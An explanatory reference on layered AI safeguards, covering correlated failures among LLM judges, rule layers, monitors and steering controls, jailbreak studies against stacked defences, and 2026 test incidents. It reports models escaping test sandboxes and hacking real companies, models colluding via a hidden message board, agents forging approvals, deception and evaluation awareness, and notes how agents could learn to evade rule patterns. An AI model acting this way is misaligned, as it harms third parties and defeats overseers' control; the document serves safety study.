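Correlation matters more as the layers get better. If two layers each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of φ = 0.43 makes joint misses about five times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. If each layer misses only 1%, the same correlation makes joint misses about 44 times as common, or one in 230 cases instead of one in 10,000. A developer who improves both layers without reducing their correlation will therefore reduce joint misses by much less than the multiplication rule implies.

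φ can be low even when two layers' misses overlap heavily. Suppose one layer misses 10% of cases and the other 1%, and the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. The weaker layer then adds no protection, but φ is only 0.30, because it can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. It is safer to report the joint miss rate, or the share of the first layer's misses that the second one catches.

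The formula suits two detectors that check the same e-mail or payment, but not steering followed by a monitor, because steering changes what the agent does and therefore what the monitor checks. The demand-rate calculation is better for that pair, provided that the monitor's miss rate is measured on attempts made under steering.

### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several layers, as a bad edit to a shared settings file would. Engineers often represent such events with a single number, the beta factor (β). *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. The paper cites an earlier study of engineered systems that reportedly had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4.

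If two layers each have a miss rate of *p*, and a share β of each layer's misses comes from a common cause while the rest arise independently, their joint miss rate is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². When *p* is 10%, the joint rate is 1.6% for a β of 0.07 and 4.4% for a β of 0.4, compared with 1% if all misses were independent.

Adding layers reduces the second term but not the first. With ten layers and a β of 0.07, the separate misses almost never coincide, but the common cause still makes all ten fail in 0.7% of cases. That rate is 70 million times the one-in-ten-billion figure, even with β at the bottom of its range.

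Common causes of failure also mean that each layer has to be more reliable. Littlewood gives the example of a system that works as long as at least two of its three components do, and that has to fail less than 0.1% of the time. If the components failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time, but with a realistic allowance for common causes, each has to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

One weakness of the beta factor is that it may change when the layers improve. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of cases, and one percentage point of this comes from a shared cause, so β is 0.1. A developer then removes nine-tenths of the separate misses. Each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to 1.9%, but the joint miss rate only falls from about 1.8% to 1.0%, because the shared cause remains. β rises to 0.53. Using the old value would give a predicted joint rate of about 0.2%. Littlewood found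 little hard evidence on whether ordinary improvement work removes common faults as readily as separate ones, so a deployer should re-estimate β after every substantial change.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Two layers that share no component, developer or fault can still fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that separate teams write to the same specification.

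They begin with every program that the teams might have written. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of these programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. Pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On that particular input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), so for any single input the multiplication rule holds. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance:

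average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what the multiplication rule predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to two safeguards drawn from a similar pool, such as two LLM judges built by different teams. Suppose 90% of harmful acts are easy to catch, and each judge misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard to catch, and each judge misses 55% of those. Suppose also that the judges fail independently within each group.

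| Harmful acts | Number | Missed by one judge | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 450 | 22.5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 550 | 302.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 325 |

Each judge misses 10% of harmful acts overall, so the multiplication rule predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is 3.25%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.25. Hard cases make up a tenth of all harmful acts but more than half of those that get past the first judge. The second judge misses 32.5% of the acts that get past the first, because they are much harder on average than the set on which its 10% miss rate was measured. The same selection effect applies to a monitor behind a steering control.

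Ten such judges would all miss the same act about one time in 4,000, instead of one in ten billion. The theorem describes an average over many possible pairs, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. It therefore gives a reason to expect overlap but does not replace measuring the pair that a company uses.

Littlewood describes a similar model, by R. P. Hughes, for identical pieces of hardware. For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps and need only one to start. If the first pump fails, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely to fail than usual. A conventional program that fails on an input always fails on it, but an LLM judge, like a pump, may fail on one try and work on the next, giving different verdicts on the same payment. A company could therefore gain something by running one judge several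 times, but the runs would share the same hard cases and so would not be independent layers.

Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems in which several programs vote and the majority wins. In one of their invented examples, a single program fails on average once in 5,000 runs, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs according to the multiplication rule, but seventeen according to their model.

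Voting can raise the miss rate on the hardest cases. If three of the judges in the table vote on each payment, their overall miss rate falls from 10% to 6.4%, but on the hard cases it rises from 55% to 57%, because most judges are wrong about those. If any one judge can block a payment, the overall rate falls to 1.7%, but false alarms become more common because a single mistaken judge can hold up a legitimate payment.

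The result depends on a variance that is hard to measure, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual. The model's prediction still seems to hold for programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 cases in which at least two such programs failed together, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent.

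### Layers that find different cases hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, replied that developers can deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) are the chances that methods A and B fail on input *x*, the joint miss rate becomes:

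average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two layers can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

A small change to the table's numbers brings the joint miss rate below the rate under independence. Suppose each layer still misses 55% of its hard cases and 5% of the rest, but the 10% of acts that are hard for one layer are all easy for the other. The remaining 80% are easy for both. Each layer alone still misses 10% of acts, but the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.05, or 0.75%, compared with 1% under independence and 3.25% when the hard cases coincide.

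Lowering the joint failure rate below that of independent layers gains little compared with avoiding a shared set of hard cases. It also requires the two layers' sets of hard cases to overlap less than they would by chance. In this example, the advantage over independence disappears once a tenth of the acts that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other. If half are, the joint failure rate is 2%. Littlewood thought that negative correlation might be very rare in practice.

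Using different methods can still help when their failures are not independent. For any single case, θ_A × θ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. A mixed pair therefore does at least as well as the average of a pair of As and a pair of Bs. If those two pairs are equally good, the company should choose the mixed one. In a worked example with hypothetical data, Littlewood estimated that a mixed pair would fail 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two components of type A and 7.6% for two of type B. The mixed pair's failures were still far from independent, since the multiplication rule would have predicted a rate of 2.9%.

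This advice does not hold if one method is much weaker, because its higher miss rate can outweigh the benefit of using a different method. Suppose judge A misses 1% of every kind of case and judge B misses 30%. Two judges of type A would jointly miss 1 case in 10,000, whereas an A and a B would jointly miss 30.

Designers can also easily overestimate how different two methods are. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes experimental evidence for deliberately diverse programs as scarce. In the experiment with coding agents, using a different agent, model or programming language did not guarantee programs that failed on different inputs. The combined failure rate also depends on the covariance of the failures, which a list of design differences does not reveal.

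A steering control depends on what the agent notices and prefers, while a monitor depends on what the agent's actions look like from outside. Some cases may still be hard for both. If an agent splits an invoice into eight payments, it may not notice anything wrong, and a judge that reads payments one at a time may not flag them, but a cap on the day's total would still stop them. The cap would do nothing about an agent that sends the supplier a forged bank confirmation to keep deliveries coming. But that agent probably registers that it is deceiving someone, which gives an escalation channel a better chance of working. For these two cases, the company would get more from pairing the channel with the cap than with the judge, even if the judge and the cap had the same overall miss rate.

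## How far safeguards have been found to fail together

Two safeguards that are equally accurate on their own can add very different amounts of protection to a third. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with four LLM judges and a rule layer, which checks each proposed action against fixed patterns without using a model. Two of the judges missed the same harmful actions almost five times as often as independent judges would have. A judge and the rule layer missed the same ones about as often as expected by chance.

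### Four judges and a rule layer

The test used 1,119 written examples of actions that an agent might take, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. Each was labelled "allow", "warn" or "block", and a miss meant that a safeguard let through one of the 560 actions labelled "block". The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Yang hid each action's written description from the judges because many descriptions named the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

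| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 29 | 6.2 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 49 | 10.0 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 10 | 12.7 |

The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of harmful actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation (φ) of 0.43. Haiku caught 89% of all harmful actions but only 30 of the 59 that Opus missed. The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku, yet it caught 52 of those 59, so only 1.3% of harmful actions got past both the rules and Opus.

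To compare pairs whose miss rates differ, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 59/560. Since ln(29/560) is −2.96 and ln(59/560) is −2.25, the pair is worth 1.32 layers, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. The rule layer and Opus together are worth 2.06 layers. Across all combinations, pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and a judge paired with the rule layer was worth between 1.80 and 2.13.

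Independent pairs score 2, but pairs that overlap completely score 1 only if their miss rates are equal. A crude list of 50 banned patterns, which missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, scored between 1.91 and 1.97 with the judges. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the list would have scored at least 1.83 even if it had caught nothing that the judges missed.

Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same one. A DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the harmful actions, scored 1.31 to 1.43 when paired with each of the other four judges, while the three pairs of Claude models scored 1.21 to 1.32. Some of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for every judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on how one rates difficulty and counts misses, so it is unclear how much else the judges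 have in common.

### When a judge sends an action to a human

The judges could also answer "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other judges each did so for 2 to 17. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang calculated every result twice, counting a review as a catch in the lenient count, which the figures above use, and as a failure to stop the action in the strict count.

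Five conclusions changed with the counting method, and each time the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better. Its miss rate was 1.4% on the lenient count, by far the lowest of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8% on the strict one. Its misses seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges on the lenient count, but on the strict count its correlation was similar to theirs. The apparent benefit of mixing judges from different companies halved on the strict count. Adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but eight of these were only reviews. On the largest of the study's three sets of actions, pairs that included the rule layer clearly beat pairs of judges in six of twelve comparisons on the lenient count and in all twelve on the strict one.

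The right count depends on what happens to an action that nobody reviews. An unreviewed payment stays blocked if the payments company holds flagged payments until the finance director has looked at them, but goes through if the system releases them after an hour. Counting every message to an escalation channel as a success could also mislead, since an agent can send the message and still forge the approval.

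### Accuracy and added protection

A company that already has three judges may gain more from adding a rule layer than a fourth judge, even if the rule layer has a slightly higher miss rate. On the strict count, the rule layer missed 13.9% of harmful actions and the judges missed 13.3% on average. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many of the actions that got past the trio would be caught by the remaining judge or by the rule layer. Added up over the four trios, the remaining judge caught 22 and the rule layer caught 86.

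Making a layer more accurate does not necessarily help either. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because any three of the judges would already have stopped every action that the new rules caught. The crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of actions, yet it still caught 9 that had got past a trio of judges. Yang warns against concluding that better rules never help, since this was a single set of rules. The results do show that a layer's miss rate, measured in isolation, can be a poor guide to what the layer adds.

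### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer did well mainly on the kinds of action its authors had anticipated. It missed 6.2% of harmful actions in the set used to tune it, and 6.1% in a larger set whose examples had prompted further rules. In a third set, which covered areas such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

The judges covered most of that gap, and on the lenient count none of them missed more than three of the 46 actions. The stack therefore depended almost entirely on the judge for those actions, although it nominally had two layers. A rule layer that misses half of an unfamiliar kind of action will stop only about half of what gets past the judge, even if the two layers fail independently. At the payments company, rules about split payments and missing approvals would not stop an agent from changing the bank details on a supplier's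 account.

The advantage of mixing rules and judges also largely disappeared in this third set, where pairs with the rule layer did better in only one of the twelve comparisons on the strict count. A company therefore has to check how much two layers overlap and how well each performs on the actions it expects.

### Why the result falls short of independence

Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but did not show that there is none. Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, Yang set a standard for independence, which was that a miss by one layer should change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met it. Three of them had too few misses to meet it even if the layers were independent. The data on GPT-5.5 and the rules are compatible with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds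 to a tenfold increase. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses are clearly related, so passing that test does not show independence.

The rule layer and the three sets of actions also come from Yang's own software project. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the contrast between rule-and-judge pairs and judge pairs was smaller. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, rule-and-judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the project's own actions. Judge pairs still scored lower, between 0.11 and 0.19.

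One of the judges changed during the test. Opus 4.8, an older model, answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5, and usually the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model's name. A repeat of the test with fixed model versions showed a similar contrast between rules and judges, but individual miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions where Sonnet 5 had missed 95, and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones where Sonnet 5 had flagged 4. A company that uses a provider's model as its judge therefore can't assume that earlier measurements still apply.

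Real agents may also react when a safeguard stops them, as OpenAI's token-splitting model did. A fixed list of actions doesn't include these reactions. An agent that learned which patterns the rules detect could also write actions that match none of those patterns.

### Seven safeguards against an adapting attacker

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) studied safeguards against misuse in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot and adapted its prompts to whatever safeguard it faced. They found that failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of safeguards they could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. Yang cites that range as matching the overlap between judges.

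The range needs correcting because attacks on different safeguards had shared the same random choices, according to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed's revised version of the study. Where a safeguard had no influence, the attacker repeated the same attack, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were. The revision uses separate attacks and runs each three times.

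Its seven safeguards are two filters that detect unusual text, two probes that read the model's activations, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of a request, and a guard model (a second language model that classifies text as harmful or not). They protected Vicuna-7B and, in a replication, Llama-2-7b-chat. Both are small models from 2023, and Vicuna is especially vulnerable to attacks.

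Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. One is whether the same requests succeed against different safeguards when an attacker tries the same 100 harmful requests on each safeguard separately. For the fifteen pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlation (φ) lay between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the attacker against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that level by more than 0.03, and the level itself varied by 0.09 depending on which runs they compared. The correlation therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness of their own.

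Most of the correlation between safeguard failures arose because the model was easier to get to comply with some requests than others. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation by one method and 83% by another. On Llama-2 the first method removed only 34%, so the share depends on the model. The overlap still matters when difficulty explains it, because a request that easily gets past every safeguard does the same damage whatever the reason.

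Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards miss the same inputs by showing them all the same 800 prompts. The failures of one filter and one probe had a correlation (φ) of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the answers of Vicuna, the unprotected model. Four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect. A test that leaves out the unprotected model cannot distinguish two safeguards with the same blind spot from two that do nothing.

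The last measure is the residual of the assembled stack, the share of requests that succeed when the attacker faces all the safeguards at once. With no safeguards, 74% of requests succeeded against Vicuna. The strongest safeguard other than the guard model reduced this to 64.7%. The six safeguards together let through 57.3%, more than the 47.3% one might expect from the share of requests that had succeeded against every one of the six separately.

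This shortfall is separate from the error in the multiplication rule, which would predict about 14% from the six individual rates, although that counts Vicuna's own resistance six times. The 47.3% prediction already reflects how far the safeguards overlapped when attacked separately, and it was still too low. Adding the other five safeguards to the strongest one lowered the rate by 7.4 percentage points, not the predicted 17.4. On Llama-2, where the prediction was 1.3%, the six together let through 6.3%, slightly more than the 5.3% for the best one alone.

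Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards and to an attacker who works against the whole stack. The safeguards interacted in the same way on harmless requests. The seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them when each ran alone, but 83 when they ran together, including 23 that none had refused alone.

The guard model provided most of the protection. Alone, it let through 3.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.3% for all seven safeguards together, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A different attacker, using about a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the guard model 19.3% of the time. A miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate against another.

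These figures should not be applied directly to a payments agent. The models are old, the tasks are single exchanges, and an agent that is only trying to pay a supplier does not search through hundreds of prompts for one that works. But there is still reason to test the assembled stack, because safeguards can also interact when nobody is attacking them, as they did on the harmless requests.

### Mistakes that language models share

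Judges from different companies probably overlap partly because language models in general make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

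Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for two judges that can only allow or block an action. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. For instance, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Across 130 models, agreement beyond this chance level rose with capability.

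Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. The judges were marking answers to exam-style questions, not harmful actions, but if the result carries over to agents, a judge will be more lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

Models' errors also overlap outside exam questions. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, the average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

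More recent work on LLM judges has produced similar findings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, no number of judges would provide more information than about 4.8 independent ones (1/0.21). The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

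A panel can do worse than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports this for LLM judges, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports it for legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and letting any one judge block an action would make use of that. But all 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, which is far more than if their errors were independent. If 15 independent models each got half the questions wrong, they would all fail together on only 0.003%.

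### A steering control paired with a monitor

None of these studies combines a monitor with an escalation channel or any other control that gives an agent a safe alternative. Yang's method could not have measured the effect of such a control, because the actions were already written and agents had no choice to make. Wiser Human let models choose, but only predicted that monitors would then have less to catch. The two stack studies also leave out human reviewers and limits such as a bank's daily cap, so they do not cover the combination of escalation channel and daily cap that looks most promising for the payments company.

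The closest available evidence comes from tests of the prompt that primes a chatbot to refuse, which is a form of steering. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined it with one of the probes on Vicuna, and 75.7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73.0% for the probe alone. Neither safeguard had much effect against this attacker, so the result is weak evidence about combining two effective safeguards. On Llama-2, the prompt cut successful requests from 14.7% to 5.3%, but adding the other five safeguards brought no further improvement. The prompt also changed the internal states that the probes read, so testing a probe without the prompt did not match the conditions in which it would run.

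Yang's pairs suggest a possible range in the absence of a direct measurement. Of the actions that Opus missed, Haiku missed 49% and the rule layer missed 12%. In the earlier example, 85 attempts were left after steering. A monitor that missed 49% of them would let about 42 through, and one that missed 12% would let through about 10. An escalation channel and an LLM judge both depend on a language model detecting that something is wrong, so a deployer who pairs them should plan for the higher figure.

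## Conditions that could defeat steering and other safeguards at once

A measured correlation between two safeguards does not cover circumstances left out of the test, such as a wrong setting or a model that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Another approach is to list such circumstances and work out which safeguards each one would defeat. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) does this for seven ways of making AI models safe.

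### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven conditions that could affect many techniques and left out those that matter to only one. For each technique, they argued from the literature whether each condition would undermine it. They ran no experiments, and they call the analysis highly exploratory.

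Three of the techniques are forms of ordinary training. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. AI feedback replaces most of these raters with a model that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the imperfect labels of a less capable supervisor.

The other four are less common. Debate trains two models to argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and the combined results train a stronger model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, so it includes activation steering.

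In the table, "yes" means the condition could make the technique fail. "Cost" means unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety. "Emergent misalignment" means narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. "Hard to judge" means checking a result is about as difficult as producing it, and "bad generalisation" means safety training has dangerous effects in new situations.

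| Technique | Cost | Jump in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
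| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses. Human feedback shares all of them except collusion, because it involves no second AI system. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the process that all three methods build on, in which developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it with examples and feedback. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model that misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks did not remove this behaviour, even when combined.

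In the table, representation engineering has only two weaknesses, early deception and bad generalisation. Debate resists early deception, so the two techniques would share only one weakness, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

The published version contains the same inconsistencies as Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint. Its text says that the models used in iterated amplification could deceive or collude, which would give that technique four weaknesses instead of two. The text also treats a jump in capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". The table and the detailed discussion list bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, but the conclusions list it among the conditions that the technique avoids. The conclusions also call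 the technique's cost moderate, while the detailed discussion calls it low. These inconsistencies don't affect the overlap between the cheap training methods, but they weaken the case for iterated amplification.

The row for representation engineering is probably too favourable to activation steering. Dung and Mai saw no evidence that the technique significantly harms performance, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally did more damage to a model's other abilities. The table also gives no probabilities, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail in different cases.

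### Extending the method to steering

Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their analysis and did not consider escalation channels. The next table extends their method to monitoring, escalation channels and containment. Its ratings are judgements made for this reference, not measurements. "Situational steering" covers instructions, notices and escalation channels.

| Condition | Situational steering | Activation steering | Training | Monitoring | Containment |
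|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model hides its aims | Fails: it has no reason to report itself | Weaker: nobody may know which internal pattern to change | Fails: it behaves well in practice cases | Weaker: its reasoning can mislead | Holds |
| Evaluation awareness | Weaker: tests may overstate the effect | Weaker: tests may overstate the effect | Weaker: good behaviour may be limited to tests | Weaker: the agent's belief can persuade the judge | Holds: limits do not depend on beliefs |
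| Channel distrusted or unanswered | Fails | Holds | Weaker: a habit of asking needs an answer | Holds, with more to catch | Holds, with more to stop |
| Large rise in capability | Weaker: harmful routes succeed more often | Unclear: most tests used small models | Weaker: people judge the work less well | Weaker: the agent outgrows its judge | Weaker: the agent finds unknown gaps |
| One overloaded reviewer | Fails: nobody answers | Holds | Holds | Weaker: alarms go unread | Weaker if the reviewer grants exceptions |
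| One misconfigured environment | Weaker: instructions may become false | Holds unless the same settings control it | Weaker: the model acts on false beliefs | Fails if it shares the faulty settings | Fails |
| Pressure to cut costs | Weaker: nobody staffs the channel | Weaker: less testing of side effects | Mostly holds: it also makes the product better | Weaker: every check costs time and money | Weaker: limits make the agent less useful |

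Situational steering does not fully hold under any of the seven conditions, because it depends on what the agent believes and on someone being available to answer. Containment fails outright only when someone has set it up wrongly. For the payments company, this is another reason to pair the escalation channel with the bank's daily cap. But if the deputy finance director both answers the channel and approves exceptions to the cap, both safeguards are weaker when the deputy is exhausted.

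### A shared assumption in the 2026 test incidents

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 went wrong because a single error disabled more than one safeguard. The misconfigured environment behind Anthropic's three incidents belonged to Irregular, which builds test environments for AI developers. In its exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

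Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target and extracted credentials and production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed.

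Several safeguards should have kept these models from reaching a real target. Irregular's environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The prompt described the situation, classifiers normally block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, staff could review the logs, and the models had been through safety training. All of these except the training depended on the belief that there was no internet connection. Anthropic had left the classifiers off to measure what the models could do, and it accepts that this is safe only when the environment is contained. It also concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

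The prompt made things worse by telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and setting no limits on where they could search. Once the connection was open, that description was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Safety training was the only remaining safeguard, and it did not prevent any of the attacks. Even the research model's decision to stop depended a good deal on luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

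In replays of the first three incidents, the missing classifiers, which are used in Anthropic's released products, would have blocked every attack. A different classifier, which checks the actions of coding agents, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that this last figure was so low because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

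Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular gave its models access to the public internet, and Meta blamed an Irregular misconfiguration in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to a news report that Willison quotes, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Four developers were thus exposed to one contractor's mistakes, so none could count the others' tests as independent evidence that such environments were safe.

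The public accounts do not show that the same setting was wrong every time. Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. However, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred. In a separate error, the name of a fictional target matched a real domain in tests of Anthropic's models and, according to a passage that Willison quotes, in tests of OpenAI's. Irregular normally checks for such matches, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

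The incident at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, had a different cause. ComplexDiscovery classes it as a containment failure. OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the environment's software, then broke into Hugging Face and took the test answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had also been helping each other through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI's containment and its oversight of the models therefore failed in the same episode.

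Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and began to contain it. That safeguard did not depend on OpenAI's test environment or on what OpenAI believed about that environment. But outside detection can't be relied on. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, developers will overestimate every safeguard they test on it. Evaluation awareness may explain part of the fall in blackmail in Wiser Human's experiments, since a model that suspected a test could have concluded that the testers wanted it to use the escalation channel.

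The opposite mistake is dangerous too. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. For example, a payments agent that thinks the supplier's threat is a drill might forge the approval because it believes no money will move.

Anthropic investigated how Mythos 5 came to treat the real internet as a simulation. Researchers showed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had treated about 1% of them as real and explained 72% as parts of the simulation.

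Researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to the attack, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour didn't change, and it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. When researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued on its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

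Different information changed Opus 4.7's behaviour. It already treated its target as a real company, so a record showing that the company was several years old barely changed its behaviour: it acted against the company in 67% of replays, down from 69%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read without changing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. A compliance notice therefore has to address the belief that the agent's decision depends on, which can differ between models.

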